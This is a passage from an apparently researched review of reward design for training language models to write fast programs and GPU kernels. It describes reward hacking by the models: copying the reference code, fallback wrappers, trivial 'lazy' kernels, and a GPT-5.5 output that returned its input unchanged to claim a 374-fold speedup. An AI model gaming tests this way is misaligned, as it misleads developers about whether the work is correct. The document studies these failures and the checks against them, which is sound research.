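- p100 is the share of generated programs that are correct, whatever their speed.
- p50 is the share that are correct and rank in the fastest 50 per cent of human solutions to the same problem.
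- p30 and p10 apply the same rule with the fastest 30 and 10 per cent.

Suppose a problem has 200 correct human solutions and a new program ranks 50th for speed. It is in the fastest 25 per cent, so it counts towards p100, p50 and p30, but not p10. If it gives one wrong answer, it counts towards none of them. A correct program that runs out of time on a large optimisation test still counts towards p100, so p100 measures only correctness.

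### What better tests achieved

Chambon and colleagues first trained Qwen 2.5 7B in several simple ways. Besides standard RLVR, they tried linear and logarithmic versions of a raw run-time reward, which gave correct programs a higher score when their average run time was lower. The last column of the table is p50 divided by p100, the share of correct programs that were also in the faster half.

| Reward | Tests | p100 | p50 | p30 | p10 | Correct programs in the faster half |
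|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLVR | Original | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 41% |
| Run time, linear | Original | 44.9 | 18.9 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 42% |
| Run time, logarithmic | Original | 43.2 | 18.0 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 42% |
| Standard RLVR | DMC-Optim | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 44% |
| Run time, linear | DMC-Optim | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 50% |
| Run time, logarithmic | DMC-Optim | 42.5 | 21.2 | 11.1 | 3.5 | 50% |

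On the original tests, the run-time reward made almost no difference. Its best p50 score was 18.9, compared with 18.0 for standard RLVR. Two single runs of this model would have to differ by about 2 points at p50 to clearly exceed the variation between training runs, so a gain of 0.9 could easily be chance. The weak-signal view predicts this result, because the reward favoured faster programs but the tests gave it little to measure.

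DMC-Optim's tests could reveal differences in speed, and with them the model learned something from the run-time reward. Half of its correct programs were in the faster half of human solutions, up from 44 per cent with standard RLVR on the same tests. But fewer of its programs were correct, so the score at p50 rose only from 20.6 to 21.7.

Better tests without any speed reward raised p50 from 18.0 to 20.6. Most of this model's gain came from extra correctness tests, which alone raised the score to 19.8. The rest came from adding long-running tests, which a very slow program can fail by exceeding the time limit. In the same comparison, adding the long-running tests raised a larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, from 24.6 to 28.7, but barely changed CWM, another 32-billion-parameter model, which moved from 35.5 to 35.6. Long tests can therefore teach some speed through time limits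 alone, but the effect is unreliable.

Standard RLVR on the original tests can make correct programs slower on average. Between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, the larger Qwen model's p100 score rose from 49.2 to 54.8, while its p50 score fell from 22.2 to 21.1. The share of its correct programs that ranked in the faster half therefore fell from 45 to 39 per cent. Chambon and colleagues suggest that the model stopped writing some of the fast programs it wrote before, though it may instead have learned to solve extra problems mainly with plain, slow programs.

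The most direct evidence for the weak-signal view comes from changing the training problems. The researchers used a reward based on a program's speed rank and trained the model on problems where human run times barely differed, instead of problems where they differed widely. After 5,000 steps, the p30 score was 43.5 per cent lower in relative terms, and the p10 score was 50 per cent lower. The two sets of problems may differ in other ways, such as the kinds of algorithm they require, but the size of the loss suggests that a speed reward needs problems where speed varies.

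The form of the reward made a larger difference than good tests and timing did by themselves. With the same tests and isolated servers, a reward given only to programs that were both correct and fast enough reached 31.3 at p50, almost 10 points more than the raw run-time reward. However, the change of problems suggests that this reward also depends on a clear speed signal.

A weak measurement can also hide the fact that a model has already learned to write faster programs. Chambon and colleagues evaluated eight versions of the smaller Qwen model on LiveCodeBench with a limit of 0.1 seconds per test. All eight scored between 29.6 and 30.6 per cent, so they looked equally fast, and a reward based on that limit would have had almost no difference in speed to reinforce. The researchers then compared the total run times of each model's median correct program for each problem. Excluding draws,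 four versions trained under a speed requirement beat the standard RLVR model in 68.5 to 73.0 per cent of these comparisons.

### Training with small and large inputs

A reward can also encourage speed without using a measured run time. If tests have a time limit, a slow program fails once the input is large enough. *Correctness vs Efficiency* used this to vary how fast a program had to be to pass, while keeping a pass-or-fail reward. The paper comes from the same laboratory as DMC-Optim and shares several authors with it, so the two are not independent evidence.

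The researchers trained six policies from the same starting model on the same problems. Five earned a reward for passing every test whose input was shorter than a cap, which ranged from 100 to a million characters. The sixth had to pass every test to earn it. A brute-force program, which tries every possibility, could earn full reward under a low cap and fail under a high one.

The researchers then evaluated all six policies on the full LiveCodeBench tests. They ran each problem's tests in order of input size, stopped at the first failure, and recorded its cause. The table shows results on hard problems for a 32-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs per condition.

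| Tests used in training | Exceeded time or memory limit | Wrong answer or crash |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs under 1,000 characters | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 37.5% ± 0.7 |
| All tests | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

The full tests halved the number of programs that ran out of time or memory, but wrong answers and crashes rose by at least as much. Solve rates across the whole benchmark were 61.7 and 61.6 per cent in the two conditions, and the rates on hard problems also stayed close late in training.

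The exchange also appears on individual problems. In 43.7 per cent of the cases where the policy trained with the loosest tests ran out of time or memory on a hard problem, the policy trained with the full tests gave a wrong answer or crashed. One problem asks where a set of horizontal bars will come to rest as they fall through a grid. The policy trained with the loosest tests tried several shortcuts, abandoned them and simulated the fall step by step. All five of its attempts passed, while all five from the policy trained with the full tests gave wrong answers. That policy began with a segment tree, a data structure for fast queries over ranges, but processed the bars in the wrong order.

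Both the quality of the speed signal and the ability of the model seem to limit learning. If a weak signal were the only obstacle, stricter tests should have produced more programs that were both correct and fast. Instead, they led the model to attempt faster algorithms that it often could not complete correctly. The 32-billion-parameter model traded correctness for faster algorithms only on hard problems, while a seven-billion-parameter model already did so on medium ones.

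The experiment does support the weak-signal view's claim that small inputs encourage slow programs. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained one model on DMC's original tests and another on CodeContestsPlus, which has fewer tests but a much wider range of input sizes. On hard problems, 28.9 per cent of the first model's programs exceeded the time or memory limit, compared with 15.8 per cent of the second model's. Adding small tests is therefore a poor substitute for adding large ones.

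A finer score from the same tests did not help. This reward gave a program one-sixth of the total for each cap it satisfied, so a program that worked on medium inputs earned more than one that worked only on tiny ones. The resulting policy made the same trade-off between slow and wrong programs as the pass-or-fail policies, and a smoother version of the reward did slightly worse. Partial credit distinguishes more outcomes, but it still does not show the model why a program failed.

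The researchers also tried supplying that information during training by showing the model some of its failed programs, with a summary of the wrong answers and timeouts, and asking for a new solution. A control model got the same number of extra attempts without the failed code or the summary. On the original task, the informed model solved 62.6 per cent of all problems and the control solved 61.2 per cent. On hard problems, the figures were 30.9 and 30.8 per cent. *Correctness vs Efficiency* treats these results as exploratory, and gains in other settings were smaller and less consistent.

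### Checking whether the slow programs were correct

A program that exceeds its time limit may also contain a bug that would appear only if it ran longer. If most of the slow programs were also wrong, the exchange between slow and wrong programs would partly reflect how they were labelled. The researchers therefore reran every program that had exceeded a limit, allowing 100 times the original time.

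Depending on the setting, 16 to 40 per cent of these programs then passed every test, so they were correct but slow. Between 5 and 14 per cent ran out of memory, some gave wrong answers, and about 42 to 68 per cent still did not finish. The researchers then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge several times, from the code, whether each unresolved program was correct in principle. They took the majority verdict and reviewed disagreements by hand.

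After both steps, they moved 5 to 32 per cent of the slow programs into the wrong category. The exchange was still present after this correction. For the model that reasoned without tools, 153 programs exceeded a limit after training on the loosest tests, compared with 104 after training on the full tests. The correction reduces these figures to about 126 and 83, so the proportional gap is almost unchanged.

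The weak point is that a language model had to judge more than half of the slow programs in every condition, and it may have missed bugs in many of them. But the missed bugs would overturn the result only if they were much more common among programs from the loosely trained policies than among the others.

### Extrapolating between two sets of weights

The loosely and strictly trained models start from the same weights, the numbers that determine how a network behaves. Subtracting one set of final weights from the other therefore gives a direction of change from slow programs towards fast ones. *Correctness vs Efficiency* tested what happens when a model moves further in that direction without any more training:

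new weights = (1 − α) × loose weights + α × strict weights

Setting α to 0 gives the loosely trained model, setting it to 1 gives the strictly trained one, and values in between blend the two. Setting it to 2 doubles the difference between the loose model and the strict one, so a weight of 0.30 in the loose model and 0.34 in the strict model becomes 0.38.

Blended models produced intermediate mixtures of slow and wrong programs, and extrapolated models continued the trend. On the 141 medium and hard problems that both the strict model and the extrapolated model with α at 2 solved, the extrapolated model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average (95 per cent confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27), measured on each problem's five largest tests. They were 1.30 times as fast on average where the strict model's program took more than a second. A language-model judge attributed 47.9 per cent of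 the clear improvements to better algorithms or data structures, and 32.7 per cent to faster input handling or other small savings.

Training produced these gains without ever measuring how long programs took to run. The only speed signal was whether programs passed large tests within their limits, and that was enough to find a direction that led to faster programs. Nearby weights could also produce faster programs than the strict model did, so on these problems the strict model was not writing the fastest programs the network could write.

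The 141 problems in that comparison exclude any that the extrapolated model failed, so the speedup of 1.14 is an average for the programs that still worked. Moving past the strict model tends to increase wrong answers, and someone who adopted the extrapolated model might have to accept more failures on other problems. When the model could call a Python tool, its solve rate on hard problems stayed nearly level up to an α of 1.5. At more extreme values, it increasingly used up its output allowance before it produced a usable program.

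### Copying with an exact clock

GRPO and RLOO settled on copying even with a simulated, noise-free clock, which is the clearest objection to the weak-signal view. Copying can therefore occur without timing noise, and removing the noise would not reliably prevent a collapse.

TailRL learned to write much faster programs from the same tests and timings, so the signal must have separated copies from faster programs well enough for a model to learn the difference. This answers the possible objection that a short test may be uninformative even when it is timed exactly.

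The weak-signal view is better supported in tasks that start from a problem statement. In those tasks, long tests and isolated timing seem necessary for a model to learn much about speed, even though they helped little when the reward was raw run time.

Noise could also affect a model that has already begun to copy. When a group contains only copies, timing noise still gives them unequal rewards, so training reinforces some and discourages others for reasons unrelated to speed. These updates might occasionally push the policy away from copying, but they contain no information about how to make a program faster.

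## The view that the model cannot yet find the fast program

A model may return copies because it cannot write anything better. If every serious attempt at a faster program fails, only a copy or a trivial edit earns a reward, and dividing credit differently or timing programs more accurately will not change that. The small model that learned to copy C++ programs could sometimes do better, since about 2 per cent of its programs were correct and faster before training began. GPU kernels are a harder test, because many models struggle to write one that works.

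### Kernels, fusion and the PyTorch reference

A graphics processor (GPU) performs thousands of simple calculations at once. Programmers write kernels, the programs that run on it, in CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++, or in Triton, a higher-level language that resembles Python. Models are trained on little of this code before reinforcement learning. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) reports that CUDA makes up less than 0.01 per cent of the Stack, a large public collection of source code.

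The model starts from a PyTorch reference, a few lines of Python that call ready-made operators such as convolution or ReLU. PyTorch normally runs these operators one after another. Each one reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its result back, and for simple operators this traffic takes longer than the arithmetic. Operator fusion combines several operators into one kernel. When a ReLU follows a convolution, a fused kernel can set the convolution's negative outputs to zero before writing them to memory, so the GPU doesn't have to store an intermediate result and read it back.

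Fusing simple operators is fairly easy, but replacing a compute-heavy one such as convolution is not. PyTorch passes convolutions to cuDNN, a library that Nvidia's engineers have highly optimised, so a new kernel has to compete with that library. A copy of the reference already uses this expert code for the hardest part of the task.

KernelBench's Level 1 tasks are single operators, Level 2 tasks are short sequences with operators that can be fused, and Level 3 tasks are larger pieces of neural networks. Most studies measure speedup against ordinary PyTorch, but some use PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, which is harder to beat because it already fuses many operators.

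### When a copy is the only correct program

Baronio and colleagues trained models to write CUDA kernels for 180 tasks from Levels 1 and 2. The reward was 0.3 plus the speedup for a correct kernel and 0 for a wrong one. In early experiments, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model often avoided the task by copying the PyTorch reference, inheriting the reference's code, or wrapping a broken kernel in a routine that called PyTorch when the kernel failed.

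They argue that the model could not write correct kernels, so these outputs were probably the only ones that earned any reward, and that GRPO then reinforced them disproportionately. In a group of 15 failures and one copy, the copy earns a reward of 1.3 and has an advantage of 3.87. A lone threefold speedup would earn 3.3 but have the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the single reward. A copy on a task that the model cannot solve is therefore reinforced as strongly as a rare fast kernel on another task.

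This account holds that the model never produces fast programs, whereas the view that training reinforces the most dependable answer holds that the model produces them too rarely for training to favour them over copies. Both predict the same behaviour. Drawing thousands of samples from the untrained model would distinguish between the two explanations, but Baronio and colleagues do not report such a test for the smaller model.

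They switched to QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained to reason at length. It wrote enough working kernels for training to make progress.

### What the stronger model left undone

QwQ-32B still found an easy way to earn reward on Level 2 tasks by fusing only simple operators, such as ReLU, and leaving the convolution to PyTorch. Eliminating a ReLU that takes 5 per cent of the run time gives a speedup of only 1.05, while cutting a tenth off the run time of a convolution that takes the other 95 per cent gives 1.10. The larger gain requires a faster convolution than cuDNN's, whereas almost any working ReLU kernel is safe.

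Baronio and colleagues responded by giving zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators. They also gave zero to code containing the keywords for the fallback routine or for inheriting the reference unchanged. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models for GPUs made by the Chinese company Moore Threads, also treats a forbidden call to PyTorch as a complete failure.

Such a ban lowers the break-even probability. Suppose a model can reliably write a custom convolution that runs at half the speed of PyTorch's, and could attempt one that runs 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch's. Without the ban, a copy earns 1.3 and the faster kernel earns 1.8, so the attempt has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 72 per cent of the time. With the ban, the best safe answer earns 0.8 and the threshold falls to 44 per cent. But the ban does not help a model that cannot write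 any correct kernel, because every rollout earns zero.

After training, the researchers tested the model on 100 new tasks, with 16 separate attempts per task and eight rounds of revision per attempt. The table uses the best kernel for each task. The third column gives the average speedup, counting unsolved tasks as 0, and the last column divides that average by the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean speedup, all tasks | Mean speedup, solved tasks |
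|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B before training | 56% | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Trained on single attempts | 82% | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Trained on repeated revision | 82% | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 0.78 | 2.05 |

Both forms of training helped the model solve more tasks, but training on revision produced faster kernels. When the model trained on single attempts, its reward stopped rising after about 50 steps. Baronio and colleagues note that many kernels were one small fix away from working but still earned 0, and that the model concentrated on correctness instead of taking risks. The high figure for o4-mini may be partly due to which tasks it solved, since it solved only 38 per cent and these may mostly be tasks where large speedups are easy.

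Revision also reduced the penalty for failure. Each version of a kernel received its own score plus 0.4 times the next version's score, 0.16 times the score of the one after that, and so on. A broken kernel followed by a final version that scored 1.8 therefore received 0.72 instead of 0. An ambitious attempt that failed could still be reinforced if it led to a fast kernel.

One of the new tasks, a three-dimensional convolution followed by three light operations, shows what this made possible. The trained model's first kernel replaced all four operations and ran at 1.06 times PyTorch's speed. The second version did not compile, the third ran at only 0.61 times PyTorch's speed, and the fourth reached 1.19 times. On the seventh turn, the model fixed the size of the convolution's window as a constant, which let the compiler unroll three inner loops and raised the speed to 1.93 times PyTorch's.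 So the trained model could write a competitive convolution, at least for that input size. The untrained model had a reason not to try as long as it could leave the convolution to PyTorch.

The ban also forbids some programs an engineer might sensibly write, such as one that keeps cuDNN's convolution and fuses everything around it. Slow custom kernels are still allowed, so they remain a safe answer. In a typical attempt with eight revisions, the trained model produced a correct kernel 46 per cent of the time but beat PyTorch only 15 per cent.

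In smaller trials, raising the bonus for correctness from 0.3 to 1 made the model concentrate on correct kernels and explore faster ones less, and the reward eventually fell. Removing the bonus led to a plateau. Baronio and colleagues conclude that a small bonus is best, although these runs were short and did not let the model revise its attempts.

### Measuring whether a kernel covers the main cost

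Liu and colleagues define lazy optimisation as writing correct but trivial kernels that bring no meaningful speedup. Their environment rejects a program that runs no custom kernel, but it allows PyTorch operators alongside one, so they had to find another way to discourage a model from replacing only the easy parts.

They first taught Qwen models with eight and 14 billion parameters to imitate GPT-5's solutions to 8,000 tasks, each revised over five turns. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, allowing up to three turns per attempt. The check was still necessary, since training without it stalled after about 50 steps. With the check, the share of the larger model's Level 2 kernels that broke the rules fell from about 20 per cent to 3 per cent during training. The researchers considered two possible causes of the remaining lazy kernels. One was unstable training. The software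 that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and these differences can build up. Discarding the samples with the largest differences made training steadier, but the share of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2 levelled off at about the same point as before. The other possible cause was the reward. A correct kernel scored 1 plus its speedup, so a trivial improvement scored almost as much as a useful one.

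To change the reward, they used a profiler, a tool that records how long the GPU spends on each operation. In one lazy program, the model had replaced only a summation, and its kernel accounted for 0.014 per cent of GPU time. In a better program, the model's kernels accounted for 86.15 per cent. The new reward for a correct program is:

reward = 1 + speedup + (time in the model's kernels ÷ total GPU time)

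Suppose a reference spends 95 microseconds on a convolution and 5 on a ReLU. The table compares three correct replacements.

| New program | Speedup | GPU time in custom kernels | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU twice as fast, convolution left to PyTorch | 1.03 | 3% | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| One fused kernel, half as fast as the reference | 0.5 | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| One fused kernel, 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 | 100% | 2.5 | 3.5 |

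If the lazy program is the safe answer and a failure earns nothing, the new reward lowers the break-even probability for the fast fused kernel from 81 to 59 per cent. It also gives the slow fused kernel a higher reward than the lazy program. Liu and colleagues say that the speedup term dominates and so prevents the model from claiming coverage with inefficient code, but it does not do so here. The higher reward may still be useful, because a model that can write a slow convolution is closer to writing a fast one than a model that never tries.

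A second measure filters lazy kernels out of the training data. The filter discards every program whose custom kernels take less than 30 per cent of GPU time and keeps every program whose custom kernels take more than 40 per cent. Between those limits, the probability of keeping a program rises with the percentage. A sharp cutoff at 30 per cent worked less well than this gradual one, but better than training with no filter and no profiling reward.

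Both measures use the profile of the new program, which can penalise a very good kernel. For example, if a custom kernel cuts an operation from 50 microseconds to 5 in a program that took 100, the program becomes 1.82 times as fast. But the kernel then takes only 5 of the remaining 55 microseconds, or 9 per cent, so the filter would discard it. Measuring the share of the *original* run time that the new kernels replaced would avoid this.

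In the ablation, the profiling reward and the filter together clearly raised the share of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2, which steadier training alone had not done. Liu and colleagues show the comparison only as training curves, so how much each measure contributed is uncertain. The results for their final models, named Dr. Kernel, show more clearly how much lazy optimisation remained. The table gives the share of all Level 2 samples that reached each speedup, then the second column as a share of the first.

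| Model | At least 1 | At least 1.2 | At least 1.5 | Share of the first group reaching 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model after imitation only | 8.8% | 5.6% | 1.8% | 64% |
| Dr. Kernel, 8B | 46.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 43% |
| Dr. Kernel, 14B | 49.2% | 25.6% | 7.4% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 13.1% | 61% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.0% | 26.7% | 9.2% | 53% |

After reinforcement learning, the smaller model produced more than three times as many kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2, but the training added even more kernels that barely beat the reference. The larger Dr. Kernel model did better at every threshold. GPT-5 produced almost twice as many kernels with a speedup of at least 1.5, although its share of kernels that matched the reference was slightly lower. This suggests that a model's ability limits the larger speedups even when the reward favours them.

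The convolution is again the clearest example. During training, the models tried to write it in Triton but could not match cuDNN, so they went back to fusing the operations around it. Even the program with 86.15 per cent coverage still used the library for a convolution. Liu and colleagues call this difficulty one of the root causes of lazy optimisation, but they also argue for a reward that identifies the main bottleneck.

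The gains shrank when PyTorch's compiler was the baseline. Only 1.9 per cent of the larger model's Level 2 kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as the compiled code, compared with 3.6 per cent of GPT-5's. Many of the speedups over ordinary PyTorch therefore probably came from fusions that a compiler can already perform.

### GPT-5 and the limits of a stronger start

Tehrani and colleagues chose GPT-5 because a model that rarely writes valid kernels gets zero reward on nearly every attempt and so cannot learn. They also tried Qwen models with four, eight and 32 billion parameters, but the rewards soon stopped rising. Model size is probably not the only reason, since Liu and colleagues made good progress with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model that had first been trained to imitate GPT-5's kernels.

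GPT-5 is more capable than smaller models, but its kernels still had to be checked. Tehrani and colleagues list six kinds of degenerate kernel they observed. The simplest called PyTorch's existing operator directly. Others passed PyTorch's finished result through a custom kernel that only copied it, or used custom kernels to add zero and multiply by one. Tehrani and colleagues do not report how often GPT-5 returned the baseline operator, so it is unclear whether it did so less often than smaller models.

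Their first check traces which functions a program can call and gives zero reward if the program can never reach a custom kernel. A kernel that only copies its input would pass this check, so they then use a second copy of GPT-5 to judge whether the code does meaningful work. The researchers did not compare training with and without these checks, so the checks' effect on the final model is unknown.

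Training raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in a single attempt from 43.7 to 77.0 per cent. The share on which it beat PyTorch's compiler rose only from 14.8 to 21.8 per cent, so the proportion of its correct kernels that beat the compiler fell from 34 to 28 per cent. Its geometric mean speedup over the compiler rose from 0.73 to 0.81. Tehrani and colleagues give two reasons for the modest gain in speed: their reward did not strongly favour speed, and the trained model solved harder tasks that left less room for improvement. Both are plausible, and the first is unrelated to the model's ability.

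### Starting from correct programs

If the model cannot yet find fast programs, teaching it to write correct ones before rewarding it for speed should help. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* tested this with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote solutions from problem statements.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate its own fastest correct solutions. On Mercury, a set of LeetCode problems, correctness rose from 77.2 to 83.2 per cent, but the speed score fell from 74.8 to 66.4. They suggest that the model's few correct answers to hard problems were often brute-force programs, so imitating the fastest of them still taught it slow methods. This explanation fits the weak-model view, but they inferred it from the model's lower success rate on hard problems and did not classify the programs.

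They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. Nine-tenths of the pairs contrasted a correct program with a wrong one, and the rest contrasted a fast correct program with a slow one. After that, they used reinforcement learning to improve speed. The table compares this two-stage method with its parts. EvalPerf is a second, easier set of problems. Higher speed scores are better on both sets.

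| Training | EvalPerf speed | EvalPerf correct | Mercury speed | Mercury correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 77.5% | 74.8 | 77.2% |
| DPO only | 88.5 | 81.6% | 76.7 | 84.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (RLOO) only | 82.0 | 82.5% | 76.0 | 89.9% |
| DPO, then RLOO | 88.8 | 84.3% | 79.0 | 90.8% |

The better starting model led to faster programs without a loss of correctness. On EvalPerf, however, DPO alone produced nearly all of the speed gain, and reinforcement learning added only 0.3 points. Reinforcement learning improved speed more on Mercury, by 2.4 points.

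In a separate comparison using GRPO, the researchers also got good results by starting from the base model, before its developers had trained it to follow instructions. It reached a speed score of 90.8 on EvalPerf, compared with 87.4 for the DPO start, though its correctness was lower, at 78.1 against 84.3 per cent. On Mercury the two were almost equal. The researchers attribute the base model's success to its more varied output. A model seems to need enough correctness to earn rewards and enough variety to produce some fast programs. Training for correctness can reduce that variety.

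Newer work on kernels also puts correctness first. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write kernels for AMD's processors, starts with examples of working kernels because early attempts in reinforcement learning often fail to compile. It then gives partial credit for code that compiles. Baronio and colleagues had also rewarded compilation, and their model learned to write kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct. The initial examples in *AMDKernelVault* may make this less likely, but the projects differ in too many ways to be sure.

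*KernelZero* (2026) first has a model learn from a teacher that applies four standard principles of kernel optimisation. During reinforcement learning, it rewards speed only when the share of correct kernels in a group reaches a set threshold, which keeps a weak model from being trained for speed too early. But on the hardest tasks, where few attempts work, a rare fast kernel gets no extra reward for its speed.

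### Whether more attempts find faster programs

A model that fails to find a fast kernel in one attempt may find one over many attempts. Tehrani and colleagues placed their trained GPT-5 inside MakoraGenerate, a system that runs several agents in parallel and reuses the best kernels found so far. The system solved up to 97.4 per cent of tasks and beat PyTorch's compiler on 72.9 per cent. Its average speedup was 2.12, compared with 0.81 for the same trained model in a single attempt. Liu and colleagues found a smaller gain when they let their larger model revise its Level 2 kernels over more turns and kept the best version, which raised the share with a speedup of at least 1.2 from 25.6 to 47.8 per cent.

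These models could therefore contribute to much faster kernels than they usually wrote. Whether a group of rollouts includes a fast program depends on the number of attempts, the feedback and the starting program as well as the model. When Tehrani and colleagues allowed more attempts without detailed feedback about bottlenecks, correctness improved but speed did not reliably improve.

The range of tasks that are too hard for models has also changed quickly. A survey, *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), reports that CUDA Agent beat ordinary PyTorch on 99 per cent of Level 1 tasks, after large-scale reinforcement learning with access to testing and profiling tools. The larger Dr. Kernel model matched or beat PyTorch in 20.3 per cent of its Level 1 samples. The figures come from different set-ups, but they make it hard to argue that these tasks are beyond language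 models in general.

Lazy optimisation nevertheless persists beyond the weakest models. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) still lists it as a problem, including programs that keep the original implementation, and adopts Liu and colleagues' profiling reward and filter. Stronger models probably depend less on outright copies, because they can write other correct programs. No study here compares how often models of different strength copy under the same reward and checks, so the size of that improvement is unknown.

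A strong model can also give a degenerate answer even when it can write a proper one. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a task that applied ReLU to a large array, with test inputs that contained no negative numbers. GPT-5.5 returned the array unchanged, which was correct for every such input and produced a reported speedup of 374. Its program also contained a working ReLU kernel for other cases, so lack of ability cannot explain the shortcut. A single test with negative numbers could have caught it, but a ban on PyTorch's operators might not have.

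## The case for the strict gate

A strict gate gives every incorrect program the same reward, whether it fails to compile or achieves a twentyfold speedup with one faulty boundary case. The argument for this is that if failures got partial reward, a model could fail on purpose to collect it. Wrong programs are also much easier to make fast than correct ones. However, partial reward would make ambitious rewrites less risky. If a copy gets a reward of 1 and a threefold speedup gets 3, an attempted rewrite needs a 33 per cent chance of success to match the copy's expected reward when failure gets 0, but only 20 per cent when failure gets 0.5.

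### What the share of tests passed leaves out

Suppose a program must decide whether any route through a network costs no more than a given budget. A few links have negative costs, such as a toll road that pays a refund, and the original program uses a slow method that handles them correctly. The task has 100 tests, and the right answer is "no" in 95 of them. The table compares four programs a model might write. The last column shows the reward each would get under a looser rule that multiplies the speedup by the share of tests passed.

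| Program | Tests passed | Speedup | Strict gate | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faster method that fails when refunds matter | 98 | 15 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Prints "no" without reading the input | 95 | 20 | 0 | 19.0 |
| Sound faster method, but with "yes" and "no" swapped | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The program that prints "no" without reading the network gets the highest reward under the looser rule. A correct program has to read the network before it can answer, so it can hardly be as fast.

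Most of the speedup in the program that mishandles refunds could come from the work it leaves out. The original is slow because it handles refunds, so repairing the new program may mean returning to the slow method. This weakens the case for giving it partial credit, although it looks like a better candidate because it fails only two tests.

The last program fails every test, but it is the closest to being useful, because swapping two words would make it correct and three times as fast as the original. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that some well-reasoned solutions to programming problems failed over a small slip, such as a missing import, while some with flawed reasoning passed by luck.

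The strict gate gives no reward to any of the three wrong programs. It is therefore no better at crediting the near miss, the program with the swapped words, but it has the advantage of not rewarding the other two.

### The unequal costs of slow and wrong code

A user who deploys a slow but correct program loses only time and computing power. If a fast program is wrong, someone must correct its wrong answers, often without knowing which ones they are. If a service handles a million requests a day and its program is wrong once in a thousand, it gives 1,000 wrong answers a day.

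The errors that tests miss do the most harm, because the user can keep the original program when a test fails. Small test suites miss many errors. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the *SuperCoder* paper, used an average of about nine tests per program. If those tests were random inputs, a program wrong on 1 per cent of inputs would pass all nine about 91 per cent of the time. Well-chosen tests catch more errors than random ones, but even a strict gate lets some through.

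A looser gate would also reward errors that the tests detect. A model could then learn to leave out rare cases in general, including some that no test covers. Discarding programs that fail the user's tests would therefore give only partial protection.

### Paying wrong programs for speed

Chambon and colleagues tested separate rewards for correctness and speed. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for 10,000 steps in each setup. In the main comparison, a program counted as fast if it ranked in the fastest 30 per cent of human solutions. The speed-only reward ignored the separate correctness score, the additive reward was a weighted sum of the two scores, and joint training treated correctness and speed as two separate tasks.

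The table compares these rewards with a correctness-only reward and a collapsed reward, which keeps the gate by rewarding only programs that are both correct and fast enough. A graded speed score sorts programs into several bands instead of just pass or fail. The last column is p30 divided by p100.

| Reward | p100 | p50 | p30 | p10 | Correct programs in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
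| Correctness only | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 20% |
| Speed only, either score | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Joint training, pass-or-fail speed | 30.3 | 21.8 | 13.6 | 4.8 | 45% |
| Joint training, graded speed | 39.8 | 26.7 | 16.0 | 5.5 | 40% |
| Additive, pass-or-fail speed | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 | 5.2 | 42% |
| Additive, graded speed | 39.5 | 25.4 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 38% |
| Collapsed, pass-or-fail | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 6.0 | 41% |

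The model trained for speed alone scored 0.0 for correctness, which means that at most three of the 6,040 programs sampled from it (20 for each of 302 problems) were correct. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to write programs that finish quickly without solving the problem.

When a reward adds separate scores for correctness and speed, a wrong program can still gain by being fast. Suppose a simplified reward gives 0.5 for each. A program that prints a constant earns 0.5 for its speed, as much as a correct program that is too slow. If a serious attempt is correct with probability *c* and fast with probability *v*, its expected reward is 0.5*c* + 0.5*v*, which is more than 0.5 only when *c* + *v* is greater than 1. On a hard problem where 20 per cent of serious attempts are correct, more than 80 per cent would have to be fast to earn more on average than the constant program.

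When a group contains no correct program, the additive reward also gives the faster wrong programs positive advantages, so training reinforces them. Under the strict gate, these groups have no effect. They are most common on the problems that are hardest for the model, where it most needs to learn to write correct programs.

Out of every 1,000 programs, the model trained with the pass-or-fail additive reward wrote 358 correct ones, of which 151 ranked in the fastest 30 per cent. The model trained with the collapsed reward wrote 462 correct ones, of which 191 ranked that high. The share of correct programs that were fast was almost the same, at 42 and 41 per cent. Speed credit for wrong programs therefore seems to have reduced the number of correct programs without making the correct ones much faster. This comparison is imperfect because the two models may have solved different problems.

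The additive reward's p30 score of 15.1 was well above the 9.3 that rewarding correctness alone produced on the same tests. A developer with only these two options might accept the loss of correctness, but the collapsed reward did better at every threshold, so the loss was avoidable.

A second set of runs defined speed by time limits on selected tests and gave similar results. The pass-or-fail additive reward scored 39.1 at p100 and 13.7 at p30, compared with 46.9 and 17.4 for the collapsed reward. The reward for speed alone again scored 0.0.

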